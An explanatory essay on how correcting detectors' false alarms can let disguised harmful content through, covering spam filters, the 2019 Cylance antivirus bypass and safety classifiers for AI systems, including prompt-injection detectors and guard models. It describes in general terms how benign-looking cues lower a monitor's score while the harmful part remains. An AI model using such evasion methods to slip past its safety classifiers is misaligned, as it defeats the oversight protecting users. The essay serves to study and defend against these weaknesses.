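# Harmful content disguised in language that detectors have learned to trust

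## How a detector learns that some content looks safe

Spam filters, antivirus programs and the safety classifiers that screen requests to AI systems are all detectors, which pick out potentially harmful material from a stream that is mostly harmless. They sometimes miss harmful material and sometimes flag harmless material. Users complain mostly about false alarms, such as an invoice in the spam folder or a medical question that an AI system declines to answer, and the makers of detectors respond by training them to accept material of that kind. This training may also let through harmful content that resembles the accepted material.

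Correcting a detector's false alarms can make it miss harmful content that looks harmless, but it doesn't have to. Since the spam filters of the early 2000s, researchers have shown many times that features typical of harmless material can lower a detector's score while the harmful part stays in place. There is much less evidence on whether corrections for false alarms cause this weakness. The few direct comparisons suggest that the outcome depends on what the detector learns from the correction. If it learns to treat a whole style of writing as less suspicious, it may do so even when the content is harmful. But a detector that learns to separate harmful from harmless uses of the same wording can raise fewer false alarms and still catch attacks.

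### Scores, thresholds and the arithmetic of rare harm

Most detectors compute a score from an item's features and flag the item if the score is above a threshold. The features may be the words of an email, the functions a program calls, or patterns a neural network learned in training. A harmless item that is flagged is a false positive, or false alarm, and a harmful item that is not flagged is a false negative, or miss.

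Two rates summarise these errors. Recall is the share of harmful items the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports both and adds precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful. Unlike the other two, precision depends on how common harmful items are. Harm is rare in most real traffic, so high precision on a test set that is half harmful can be a poor guide to what a moderator will see.

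Suppose a service receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are harmful. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1% flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless requests. Even if it also catches all 1,000 harmful ones, about ten in every eleven alarms are false. Recall is already perfect in this example, so only a lower false-positive rate can reduce the share of false alarms.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) applies this argument to software that searches computer logs for break-ins. Axelsson assumed a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. Even if the detector catches every intrusive record and flags only one in 100,000 harmless ones, a third of its alarms are false. If it catches just 70% of intrusive records, the share of alarms that are true falls only slightly, from 66% to 58%. Axelsson had no computer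 security experiments on how people respond to false alarms, but research on plant control rooms led him to expect that most operators would stop trusting a device well before half its alarms were false.

Current detectors also become less precise as harmful content becomes rarer. *PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) tested detectors of prompt injection, which is the hiding of instructions in text that a language model reads, to redirect it from its task. The strongest detector they trained flagged 1.2% of ordinary harmless text. Its precision, the share of flagged items that really were injections, was 89% when 90% of items were harmless and 7% when 99.9% were.

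Few businesses will tolerate frequent false alarms for long. *PromptShield* (2025) expresses doubt that any provider would deploy a detector that wrongly blocks 3% of harmless use. Anthropic temporarily accepted a far higher rate when it released its language model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It deliberately set the biology classifier to block almost all biology queries and pass them to a less capable model, because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Developers objected to the model's safeguards more generally. One company founder, quoted in Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of such interventions. By August, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company had rewritten the classifier's rules to exempt benign uses and retrained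 it, and biology-related rerouting fell by about 85% in its tests.

### Four ways to correct a false alarm

Raising the threshold is the simplest remedy. The detector scores every item as before and flags fewer of them, but it can then miss many harmful items that score in the same range as the false alarms. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) describes a detector that caught only 36.9% of the attacks in one benchmark when its threshold was set to flag about 5% of a set of harmless texts containing words typical of attacks. Some harmless texts score too high for this remedy to work. Shire and Kim found that 32% of a collection of harmless texts about security and related topics scored at least 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, well within the range of the attacks' scores. No threshold in their tests brought false alarms on the texts from public sources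 down to 10% while keeping overall detection at the standard they had set.

A maker can instead retrain the detector on hard negatives, which are harmless examples chosen because they look harmful. This changes the detector's weights and therefore its scores. The training process will use any feature that separates the new examples from the attacks, including shortcuts, which predict the label in the training data but don't determine whether content is harmful. If all the new examples share a polite professional tone, the detector may learn to treat that tone as a sign of safety. The effect of retraining on recall therefore depends heavily on which examples are chosen.

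An allow-list accepts items that match known harmless ones, and it either works alongside the score or overrides it. Its safety depends on how loosely it defines a match. An allow-list can be limited to one exact file, but if it accepts anything with enough in common with that file, it will also accept a harmful program that has those common parts.

The remaining option is to remove the features that mislead the detector. The simplest detector that Shire and Kim trained adds up weights for words and word pairs, and it gave some security terms among its largest weights toward harm. One group of those terms also appeared in 22.7% of the harmless security-related texts that they drew from public sources. Deleting the terms would keep the detector from flagging many such texts, but it would also remove evidence that helps it catch attacks. A maker can also prevent any feature from lowering the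 harm score, as monotone detectors do. This reduced the detection rate by about 13% in one earlier design, according to *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026).

### A worked example

An example with invented numbers shows how a correction can help both a harmless item and a harmful one. Suppose a detector looks for three features. Feature A is typical of attacks but also appears in harmless discussion of them, and has a weight of 3. Feature B is a trace of the harmful function itself and has a weight of 2. Feature C is common in harmless material and starts with a weight of 0. The detector adds the weights of the features present and flags any item scoring above 2.5.

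A harmless item with features A and C scores 3, which makes it a false alarm. To correct this, the maker gives C a weight of −3. C is now a benign cue, a feature that lowers the harm score because it was common in harmless training data.

| Item | Features | Before the correction | C always counts −3 | C counts −3 only without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | A, C | 3, flagged | 0, passed | 0, passed |
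| Harmful, no cue | A, B | 5, flagged | 5, flagged | 5, flagged |
| Harmful, with cue | A, B, C | 5, flagged | 2, passed | 5, flagged |

The new weight removes the false alarm, and a test on harmful items without C would show no problem. But the score of the harmful item with C drops from 5 to 2, and the item passes even though it still contains B. This happens because a plain sum gives C the same weight regardless of what else the item contains.

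The size of the weight matters, because a weight of −1 would still have cleared the harmless item, with a score of 2, but left the harmful one at 4. If several cues are available, though, three of them at −1 each would bring the harmful item back down to 2. Herzog and colleagues describe this weakness in malware detectors that sum their evidence, where enough added harmless-looking features can outweigh malicious evidence that is still present.

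The last column of the table makes the correction depend on context. The score is 3A + 2B − 3C(1 − B), where each letter is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The harmless item passes as before, and the cue does not lower the score of an item that contains B. This works only if the detector can detect B and the sender cannot remove B without also removing the harm. If the harm lies entirely in what the sender means to do with the answer, a harmless and a harmful request may be identical word for word, and retraining on the text alone cannot separate them.

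Some evidence suggests that real detectors can learn corrections of the dependent kind. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) examines probes, which are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. A probe trained on attacks and closely matched harmless examples had a median false-alarm rate of 17% on such harmless examples, compared with 80% for a standard probe. It still flagged nearly all attacks written in plain text. It also stopped 95% of the attacks that had fooled the model, compared with 79% for the standard probe. These figures are for applications included in the probe's training data, which are easier to handle than new ones.

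### When senders choose their words to suit the detector

A negative weight such as the one on C can be justified. In naive Bayes, a simple statistical method that many early spam filters used, a feature's weight is the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency in harmful items to its frequency in harmless ones. If a feature appears in 2% of harmful items and 20% of harmless ones, its weight is ln(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. Treating the feature as evidence that an item is harmless is sound as long as the people who send harmful items don't adapt their writing to the detector.

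Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, pointed out that standard learning methods assume the process generating the data does not depend on the detector. Spammers broke this assumption early on by inserting words typical of legitimate mail. In the example above, if harmful senders add the cue until 20% of their items carry it, the correct weight becomes zero, but the deployed detector still subtracts 2.3. If 60% of harmful items carry the cue, the correct weight is about +1.1, so the cue is now a sign of harm even though the detector still treats it as a sign of safety.

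In its account of the biology classifier, Anthropic likewise describes sophisticated actors making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. The disguised content has the features of a class that the detector accepts, but it keeps its harmful function.

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies an economic problem close to that of deciding how much weight a detector should give a cue that people can copy. In its model, a decision-maker sees one number for each person or firm, which might represent everything a search engine can observe about a website's relevance. The number mixes true quality with gaming, which increases with the weight the decision-maker puts on the number. The decision-maker cannot simply subtract the gaming, because some agents are better at it than others. If the decision-maker updates the weight after each round of gaming, it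 may settle at a value that matches the data it produces, 0.7 in the paper's illustration. Frankel and Kartik prove that a lower weight does better. At 0.6, for example, agents game less and the number becomes more informative, even though the weight that best fits the resulting data would be 0.75.

The model concerns linear rules and squared errors in general, so nobody should use it to choose a spam filter's settings. It does support trusting a cue less than the training data alone would justify if harmful senders can easily copy it. Frankel and Kartik also note an exception from the older theory of signalling: gaming need not destroy the information in a signal that is easier to produce for those who truly have the quality it indicates. An attacker can imitate a tone of voice with almost no effort but would find it much harder to obtain verified membership of a research institution.

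### Three claims that need different evidence

The statement "attackers can hide behind benign cues" combines three claims. One is that such cues can mislead a detector. Researchers can establish this from the detector's scores alone, by adding a cue to harmful items that the detector flags and counting how many then pass.

Disguised content that fools a detector may no longer work. Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product, so some disguises that would fool a filter are useless to the sender. For malware, Herzog and colleagues distinguish changes to a program's list of features from changes to the program itself. An attack on the list alone gives only a theoretical upper bound, since an arbitrary list may not correspond to any working application. Shire and Kim count an attack as successful once the detector passes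 it, and expressly leave open whether the language model behind the detector would act on it.

The remaining claim, that the correction itself caused the weakness, is the hardest to establish. A deployed detector that misses disguised content may have missed it before anyone tried to reduce its false alarms. A researcher has to compare the same detector before and after the correction, with nothing else changed, on harmful items with and without the cue. Suppose that recall starts at 95% on both groups. If it ends at 94% without the cue and 60% with it, the correction caused the gap. Had recall on the items with the cue been 60% from the start, the gap would have existed before the correction. If recall instead falls to 70% on both groups, the correction has weakened the detector generally, much as a higher threshold would, and the cue plays no special role.

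Published corrections seldom include all four numbers. Anthropic gives a percentage for the fall in biology rerouting, but says only that the retrained classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use content, without giving a figure. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) comes closer. It compares a guard model, a separate model that classifies prompts or answers as harmful or not, before and after several kinds of retraining. In one of them, adding hard negatives cut recall on a class of harmful requests to 4%. The paper attributes this to the guard learning to discount an indirect style of writing, whether or not the content was harmful.

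## Spam filters and words common in legitimate mail

Spam is an early and well-documented case of harmful content passing a detector because it has features of harmless material. Between 2003 and 2008, researchers and filter developers measured how much ordinary text a spammer had to add to get a message through, which words worked and how far retraining helped. In most of this work, the filter had learned to favour those words from ordinary training mail, before anyone tried to correct its false alarms. The main exception is SpamAssassin, an open-source filter whose developers wrote rules to stop it from flagging legitimate mail.

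### How the filters turned words into a score

Researchers concentrated on two kinds of filter, naive Bayes and maximum entropy. Both treat a message as an unordered collection of features, mainly words, and compare the sum of the features' weights with a threshold.

For naive Bayes, the full score is:

score = ln(P(spam) / P(legitimate)) + Σ ln(P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate))

The first term reflects how much of all mail is spam, and the second adds up the weights of the words in the message. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose the evidence so far puts the odds that a message is spam at 20 to 1. A word that is eight times as common in legitimate mail cuts those odds to 2.5 to 1, and another such word cuts them to about 0.3 to 1, so the message now looks legitimate.

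The method is "naive" because it assumes words occur independently within spam and within legitimate mail. If two words nearly always appear together, the filter still counts both in full. A pasted paragraph of ordinary prose therefore counts as dozens of separate pieces of evidence.

Naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone. A maximum-entropy filter, equivalent here to logistic regression, adjusts all the weights together until their sum best predicts the labels in the training mail. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek found that the maximum-entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes at the same false-alarm rate. Its weights were also more extreme, with the most negative almost five times as large as the most negative in naive Bayes.

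### The first tests

*Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (Graham-Cumming, 2006) describes two tests that John Graham-Cumming, who worked on the naive Bayes filter POPFile, presented at a conference in 2004. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered copies were delivered. In the second, he let the sender learn which copies had arrived. After 10,000 messages to a single user, this feedback revealed a small set of words that could get spam through. He considered this method impractical and noted that an email program can cut off the feedback by not loading remote images.

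In the same year, Wittel and Wu's *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters* tested two filters trained on 3,000 spam and 3,000 legitimate messages. The test messages were variants of one short spam message, with 1,000 variants for each amount of added text. One filter, CRM114, caught every variant. The other, SpamBayes, can also return "unsure". It classified none of the variants with 100 random dictionary words as legitimate, but it misclassified 943 of the 1,000 with 100 common English words as legitimate. Training SpamBayes on the original message reduced that number only to 735.

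These results rest on a single message with very little content. Graham-Cumming reports criticism that the test emails had minimal headers, which most Bayesian filters use heavily. A SpamBayes developer later repeated the test. Meyer (2004), in *Wittel/Wu article on statistical attacks*, reports that 319 variants passed with 50 common words added, where Wittel and Wu had found none, and 781 passed with 100. But the unaltered message scored only 0.93 in the repeat, against 1.0 in the original test, so it was probably easier to get past the filter. Meyer also suspected that Wittel and Wu had trained SpamBayes in a way that did not suit it.

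### How much text it took, with and without feedback

Lowd and Meek used far more mail, training both kinds of filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled as spam or legitimate, and testing them on 10,000 later messages to different users. They set each filter's threshold to flag 10% of legitimate mail. That rate is high, but they attributed part of it to users' labelling mistakes.

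To compare the filters, they rescaled the weights so that the median blocked spam message scored 1 above the threshold. Adding words whose weights sum to −1 then gets half of the blocked spam through. The most negative weight in the maximum-entropy filter was −0.63, so one word could provide almost two-thirds of that reduction. In the naive Bayes filter, the most negative weight was −0.13.

The table gives the number of added words that would get half of the blocked spam past each filter. Where it gives a range, the number depends on which of four collections of English text the sender used to choose words.

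| How the sender chose the words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| At random from a dictionary | Made spam easier to catch | Made spam easier to catch |
| Common in English | 898–1,920 | 845–2,110 |
| More common in English than in spam | 112–257 | 149–735 |
| With feedback from 3,000–4,300 test messages | 59 | 20 |
| With feedback from 62,000–69,000 test messages | 29 | 9 |

Random words backfired because so many spammers were already adding them that an unusual dictionary word had become a slight sign of spam. Words that were merely common had little effect because they are common in spam too. Wittel and Wu had much more success with 100 common words, which may be because their test message contained little other evidence for those words to outweigh.

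A sender without feedback could still do well by choosing words that were rare in spam. Feedback further reduced the number of words needed, especially against the maximum-entropy filter. That filter was the more accurate of the two, but also the easier to fool for a sender who could test it. Whether testing was worthwhile depended on scale. Lowd and Meek thought it reasonable to send 100,000 test messages to get 10 million spam messages delivered, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts.

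These studies provide strong evidence that features of legitimate mail can mislead a filter, and weaker evidence that the disguised spam still works. The added words leave the advertisement and its link intact, but none of the studies measured whether recipients would still read a sales pitch followed by a hundred unrelated words.

### Retraining and its cost

Frequent retraining was the only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective. They added up to 100 words, from lists found through feedback, to each spam message in half of their test mail and retrained the filters on the result. They then tested the filters on the other half, with its spam altered in the same way. Before retraining, the added words made naive Bayes block 63% or 87% less spam, depending on the list, and made the maximum-entropy filter block over 99% less. After retraining, the loss was never more than 0.15%. The retrained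 filters also blocked slightly more unaltered spam than before.

Lowd and Meek called these experiments preliminary. Their spammer used the same word lists before and after retraining, but real spammers can look for new words. Retraining works only if the filter's maker can collect and label altered spam faster than spammers can find new words.

In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks*, Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008) put 30 or more words common in legitimate mail into half of the training spam. Those words then made new spam easier to catch, because they had become signs of spam instead of legitimate mail.

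Retraining a filter on disguised spam can bring back false alarms for people who use the added words honestly. Lowd and Meek reported how much spam the retrained filters blocked, but not what happened to legitimate mail containing those words. Graham-Cumming summarises a 2004 experiment in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used for training and testing. The filter's precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another, because it became more likely to classify messages as spam.

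### Judging a message in segments

Jorgensen and colleagues proposed a filter that does not need to see altered spam in training. It splits each message into segments and estimates, for each segment, the probability that it is spam. It then treats the message as legitimate only if every segment is legitimate. If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities for the n segments, the probability for the message is:

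P(message is spam) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The training mail has labels only for whole messages, so training adjusts the segment weights until the results for whole messages fit those labels. Researchers call this multiple-instance learning, and a 2026 malware detector revives it.

If a message contains an advertisement segment with a spam probability of 95% and a segment of harmless words with a probability of 2%, the formula gives 1 − 0.05 × 0.98, or about 95%. A filter that added the same evidence into one sum, with no constant term, would give about 28% and pass the message. Under the segment rule, adding another segment cannot lower the probability. This protection works only if the harmless words are in a different segment from the advertisement.

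The paper compares four ways of splitting a message. The simplest cuts it in half. Another uses the training data to sort its words into those typical of spam, those typical of legitimate mail and those that are neutral. The other two compare the message with an average spam message and an average legitimate one, by projection or by subtraction.

Jorgensen and colleagues tested these filters on 36,674 emails from a public collection, sorted by date. They trained each filter on one batch and tested it on the next, after adding up to 500 words to half of the spam in the test batch. The table shows each filter's recall with its threshold set for 90% precision.

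| Filter | No added words | 500 added words |
|---|---|---|
| Segments by word type | 96.3% | 92.7% |
| Segments by halves | 97.2% | 67.3% |
| Segments by projection | 93.8% | 60.7% |
| Segments by subtraction | 97.4% | 56.5% |
| Logistic regression, whole message | 98.6% | 56.7% |
| Support vector machine, whole message | 98.4% | 53.1% |
| Naive Bayes, whole message | 98.4% | 50.0% |

Only half of the spam contained added words, so a recall of 50% is about what we would expect if nearly every altered message got past the filter. Splitting by word type prevented most of this loss, but recall on unaltered mail was 2.3 percentage points lower than with ordinary logistic regression.

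One defence is to ignore words typical of legitimate mail altogether. When Jorgensen and colleagues tried this with logistic regression, adding such words to spam had no effect, but recall never exceeded 72.3%. The words spammers exploited also carried much of the information the filter needed to recognise legitimate mail.

Splitting also has limits. When the sender scattered the added words throughout the text, recall for the filter that cuts messages in half fell from 67.3% to 50.6%. Splitting by word type doesn't depend on position, but the filter must recognise the spam words, and the paper doesn't cover deliberate misspellings. In an extreme test, the sender knew the training mail and the selected features, and added every useful word to every spam message. Recall for the whole-message filters fell below 6%. Splitting by word type still caught 74.3% of the spam, but its precision was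 only 77.2%, and Jorgensen and colleagues considered all the filters defeated for practical purposes.

### Rules written to prevent false alarms

In all these experiments the words got their weights from ordinary training, so the results cannot show that correcting false alarms created the weakness. However, in a brief check, Lowd and Meek found that filters were more vulnerable to added words when set to flag 5% of legitimate mail instead of 10%. They gave no figures, but the result makes sense, because a higher threshold means blocked spam needs a smaller drop in score to get through.

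SpamAssassin adds up points from many rules and, by default, flags a message that reaches 5 points. The rules in one file, headed "compensation for common false positives", subtract points from mail with signs of legitimacy, such as traces of well-known email programs.

For version 2.50, an automatic search over test mail set some of these deductions as large as 6.6 points, more than the whole threshold. SpamAssassin's bug report *Some negative scores too low in 2.50 evolved scores* (March 2003) warned that such deductions worked well on the test mail but would tempt spammers. Users soon attached examples with forged headers, and one administrator reported spam with a total score below zero. LWN's *SpamAssassin 2.54* (2003) noted a "curious flood" of mail that appeared to come from two email programs at once. The developers weakened the rules in version 2.54, released in May 2003, because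 spammers had been targeting them (Van Dinter and Mason, 2004).

Before the release, a developer compared the old and new scores on mail that was about six weeks old. The share of spam caught fell from 87.7% to 86.7%, and false alarms rose from four to five among about 17,700 legitimate messages. Another developer tested the new scores on 158 spam messages that earlier versions had missed. The average score rose from 4.47 to 5.54, and the number scoring below zero fell from 13 to none. The new version changed many scores at once, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the compensation rules.

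A later episode isolates one rule. In June 2003 Findlay (2003), a SpamAssassin developer, announced that the next version would subtract points only for the verdicts of its own Bayesian component and for two schemes that vouched for senders, one of which was Habeas. Skoll (2004), in *Check this X-header out*, explains that a company copyrighted a short poem, licensed it to legitimate senders, and persuaded filter makers to let mail containing it pass. The company was to sue any spammer who copied the poem. SpamAssassin subtracted 8 points for the poem because its developers thought spammers were unlikely to forge a mark they could be sued for using.

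Spammers copied it anyway in January 2004. *Habeas* (2004), a blog post from that month, advises users of another filter, SpamSieve, to stop honouring the mark. By March, Skoll had set the mark's value to zero on his own system. An undated post, *Spamassassin*, reports that one such message scored 0.9. Without the deduction it would have scored 8.9, above the threshold of 5. The writer had received at least 20 similar messages before switching the rule off.

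The score is a plain sum, so removing only the deduction shows the rule's exact effect, and here the deduction alone let the message through. The message was also real spam that reached an inbox, so the disguise had not made it undeliverable or unreadable. Nobody published the share of all spam that got through this way. The episode also bears on Frankel and Kartik's exception for signals that are costly to fake, because copying the poem was free and a lawsuit deters only senders whom the company can find.

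### Disguised email in 2025

A list of added words can mislead even language models, which might be harder to mislead because they read words in order and in context. Tang and Li (2025), in *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection*, further trained two older models, BERT and GPT-2, as spam filters, then added words to spam that they had selected using a different, simpler filter. Both models missed all of the spam when the words were at the start of a message, between 27% and 53% when they were after the first sentence, and at most about 12% when they were at the end.

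Tang and Li attribute this pattern to the influence of early context, but a simpler explanation is possible. Their models read only the first 32 tokens (words or parts of words) of each message, so words added at the start may have pushed the spam past that limit, and the models may never have read words added at the end. Jorgensen and colleagues met the same problem in 2008 with a filter that read only the first 2,500 bytes of a message. The filter seemed fairly resistant to words added at the end until they raised the limit.

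Evidence from real mail shows that senders still add irrelevant text, but not how often it helps them get past filters. Cisco Talos' *Too salty to handle*, which covers monitoring from March 2024 to July 2025, describes widespread use of text that recipients cannot see but filters may read. Some of it breaks up suspicious words, and some adds harmless-looking sentences. In one example, a little hidden text changed how a small language model classified a phishing email's intent, from "neutral" to "positive". Cisco Talos calls the effect on email defences underexplored and gives no miss rates. It recommends removing hidden text before the filter processes the message, which would not require changing the filter's weights.

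In August 2025 Microsoft detected a phishing campaign, aimed mainly at organisations in the United States, that disguised harmful code with business vocabulary. According to Microsoft's *AI vs. AI* (2025), the attached image file contained an invisible business chart and harmful code encoded in ordinary business terms. Microsoft judged that a language model had probably written the code. An attacker therefore tried this disguise, but Microsoft blocked the campaign, so there is no evidence here that the vocabulary lowered any filter's score. The chart may have been meant for human analysts, since Microsoft says it would mislead anyone who inspected the file casually.

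Microsoft lists five signals that exposed the campaign, none of which required the filter to judge the business terms:

- The sender had addressed the email to itself and hidden the real recipients.
- The attachment was an image file with a name that made it look like a PDF.
- The file redirected to a web domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing.
- The phishing site tracked visitors and collected identifying details about their browsers.
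- The file's code was obfuscated, which counted as suspicious even though Microsoft had not seen this particular method before.

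## Cylance's antivirus and the trusted video game, 2019

SpamAssassin's developers wrote its deductions by hand, so anyone could calculate how a rule changed a message's score. The effect of a correction is harder to trace in a neural network, which learns thousands of weights together. In July 2019 two researchers showed that Cylance's antivirus, which was built around such a network, accepted most malicious programs once they contained data from a popular video game. The product also had a form of allow-list that included the game. Several news reports linked the weakness to an attempt to stop false alarms, which is plausible, but nobody outside the company had the evidence to confirm it.

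### How the product judged a file

CylancePROTECT runs on a company's computers and blocks programs it classifies as malicious. Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, patterns taken from known malware, and needs constant updates. Cylance, which BlackBerry had bought for $1.4 billion, promoted machine learning as a way to catch malware nobody had seen before. Cylance's chief scientist, Ryan Permeh, said in Vice's *Researchers Easily Trick Cylance's AI-Based Antivirus Into Thinking Malware Is 'Goodware'* (2019) that the company retrained its models only about every six months.

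Skylight Cyber's *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), the post that disclosed the weakness, describes two stages of scoring. In the first, the software turned a program file into about 7,000 numerical features, and a neural network combined them into a score from −1,000 (most malicious) to +1,000 (most harmless). A high score therefore meant safety, the reverse of the spam filters. Some features described the program's structure, which is hard to change without breaking the program. Others depended on text anywhere in the file, including text the program never used.

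In the second stage, a separate component could override the network's verdict. It held a few dozen entries called centroids, each describing a family of programs to accept or block. A Cylance patent, filed in 2017, explains the idea. Luan, Wolff and Wallace (2019), in *Centroid for improving machine learning classification and info retrieval*, treat each file as a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The main model divides this space into a malicious side and a clean side, but some clean files end up on the malicious side. The company can look for clusters of such files and draw a region around each one. A new file x falls inside a region with centre c and radius r if:

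√((x₁ − c₁)² + (x₂ − c₂)² + … + (xₙ − cₙ)²) ≤ r

The region's centre can be the average of the files in the cluster, and its radius can be the distance to the farthest file in the cluster. A region that is too large also includes files of the wrong kind, so Luan and colleagues suggest limiting the radius and replacing one large region with several small ones, although checking more regions takes more computing power.

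### From disclosure to patch

Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, published its findings on 18 July 2019. Its chief executive, Adi Ashkenazy, and chief technology officer, Shahar Zini, had added data from the game's main program file to malicious programs without changing the malicious code. This raised the score of one program, a modified copy of the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, from −852 to 999.

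Skylight Cyber also ran altered programs on virtual machines protected by Cylance's antivirus, and the antivirus didn't block them. The disguised programs still ran, whereas the spam studies had left open whether disguised messages still served their purpose. Skylight Cyber doesn't say how many programs it tested this way.

The firm had not warned Cylance before publishing. Zini told SecurityWeek, in *Researchers Claim They Bypassed Cylance’s AI-Based Antivirus*, that he and Ashkenazy considered their finding a bypass, not a software vulnerability, and that they had withheld the details needed to repeat it. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, called the disclosure completely irresponsible.

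Cylance at first suggested that the researchers might have misconfigured the product, but it soon confirmed the problem. On 21 July, BlackBerry Cylance (2019) announced that it had fixed the scoring on its cloud servers and would update the software on customers' computers within days.

On 1 August the CERT Coordination Center, a group at Carnegie Mellon University that publishes warnings about software flaws, issued its own assessment, *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), which advised customers to install the patch and add other layers of detection. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, drew attention to the warning in *Cylance Antivirus Vulnerability* (2019). These accounts describe tests by researchers and the vendor, and none reports that criminals had used the method.

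### How often the disguise worked

The published success rates range from 50% to 100%:

| Source of the figure | Files tested | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Skylight Cyber | Ten leading malicious programs of May 2019 | 100% |
| Skylight's test, reported by SecurityWeek and Vice | 384 malicious files from online collections | "Over 83%" and "about 84%" |
| Skylight Cyber, adding the game data several times | The same 384 files | 88.54% |
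| CERT/CC, citing reported results | Not specified | About 85% |
| Cylance's internal tests, reported by CERT/CC | Not specified | 50% |

Most of the higher figures probably come from the same experiment. A result of 321 or 322 files out of 384 would fit both press figures, and the number rose to 340 when the data was added repeatedly. CERT/CC doesn't mention any tests of its own, so its 85% may be Skylight's results, rounded. The table therefore does not contain several independent confirmations of a rate above 80%.

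Cylance's lower figure is harder to interpret, because the company did not describe its sample or method. It may have used different malware or added the data only once. It may also have tested the whole product, including components that could catch a file after the neural network had passed it. CERT/CC calls the 50% a "bypass creation success rate", which could mean a share of attempts rather than files.

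Skylight did not report how many of the 384 files the product would have passed without disguise, but the average scores give an upper bound. According to Vice, the average rose from −0.92 to 0.63 on a scale from −1 to 1. Since no file can score below −1, a starting average of −0.92 means that at most about 8% of the files started at zero or above. If zero was the dividing line, the added data must have changed the verdict on at least three-quarters of the files.

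CERT/CC considered the exact rate unimportant in practice, since an attacker would need little effort whether it was 50% or 85%. If an attacker has three malicious programs, each with an independent 50% chance of passing, there is a seven in eight chance that at least one will pass.

### The dispute over "universal"

Skylight called its method a universal bypass. BlackBerry Cylance replied that it affected only one of the product's anti-malware components, and only in certain circumstances. The method was not universal in the sense that every malicious file passed, since the product still caught 44 of the 384 files in Skylight's best result. Skylight had not tested other companies' products, though it expected similar methods to work on some of them.

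Skylight was using the word more loosely, for a simple treatment that works on almost any malicious program without being tailored to it. Skylight's results fit that description better than the vendor's 50% figure does. The argument that only one component failed also offers limited reassurance, because Permeh told Vice that the machine-learning verdict took precedence over the product's signatures and fixed rules. In Skylight's trials on virtual machines, the other components did not stop the programs that the network had passed.

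### Whether a correction caused the weakness

CERT/CC confirms that Cylance made uncommon design choices "to achieve a white-listing functionality", but it doesn't say why the company wanted this. Skylight wrote that it could only speculate, and suggested that the main model had been flagging safe files and missing harmful ones. SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution* said the company had put the game's files on an allow-list "perhaps" to avoid false alarms, and Loeb also wrote "perhaps". Vice stated this motive as fact and quoted Ashkenazy as saying that the company "were getting false positives for games", but he was an outside researcher and gave no source.

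The patent is better evidence because it comes from the company. It describes using centroids to clear files that the main model has wrongly marked as malicious, and also to catch malware that the model has missed. It does not mention the game. False alarms were clearly one reason for the mechanism, and they are probably why it had an entry that accepted a popular game.

In the cases Skylight describes, the altered malware passed because the neural network itself gave it high scores, not because it matched this entry on the allow-list. Skylight had considered making malicious files resemble an entry, but judged that this had little chance of working because a match depended on thousands of features, some of them extremely hard to change. The researchers used the allow-list to choose which harmless program to try.

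Skylight guessed that Cylance had first added the game to the allow-list and later retrained the network to accept it. The product would then have combined two of the four ways to correct a false alarm, and the retraining would have caused the vulnerability. This is somewhat plausible because, if the game needed an exception, an earlier model had presumably flagged it. By 2019 the network treated the game's features as strong evidence of safety, so something must have changed in between.

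But routine retraining could have produced the same change. Cylance said in its 21 July statement, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, that it was on its sixth generation of models. Each generation may have had new training files and new features, whether or not anyone was trying to fix the problem with the game. Permeh's explanation was that a model learns the attributes of good files during training, and that "it's entirely possible that we overestimated the goodness of that".

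Two of the company's employees, Slawinski and Fu, later described shortcuts of this kind in *Adversarial ML*. They call the shortcuts "snow features", after an image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow in its training pictures. Their examples include certain strings of text in program files. A network could learn such clues from ordinary harmless files, even if nobody had complained about false alarms.

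Skylight reported in a September 2019 update that data from many other games worked just as well, and named one that it had tried. It did not say whether those games were on the allow-list. If they were not, the network had probably learned to trust games in general, or features that many large commercial programs share.

Whatever its cause, the network's error resembles the plain sum's error in the worked example. For most of the files tested, the game's features outweighed the signs that the file was malicious.

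### The three repairs

Cylance said it made three changes in response. It added controls to the parser, the component that extracts features from a file, to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score. It changed the model to detect when some features carried disproportionate weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to tamper with.

The parser controls do not change the network's weights, so they help only when the parser recognises the tampering. The second repair addresses the underlying problem more directly. In the worked example, capping the combined effect of the benign cues at a reduction of 1 would still have cleared the harmless item, and no number of added cues could have hidden the harmful one. Cylance did not say whether its model used such a limit. Some later malware detectors go further and give harmless-looking features no weight.

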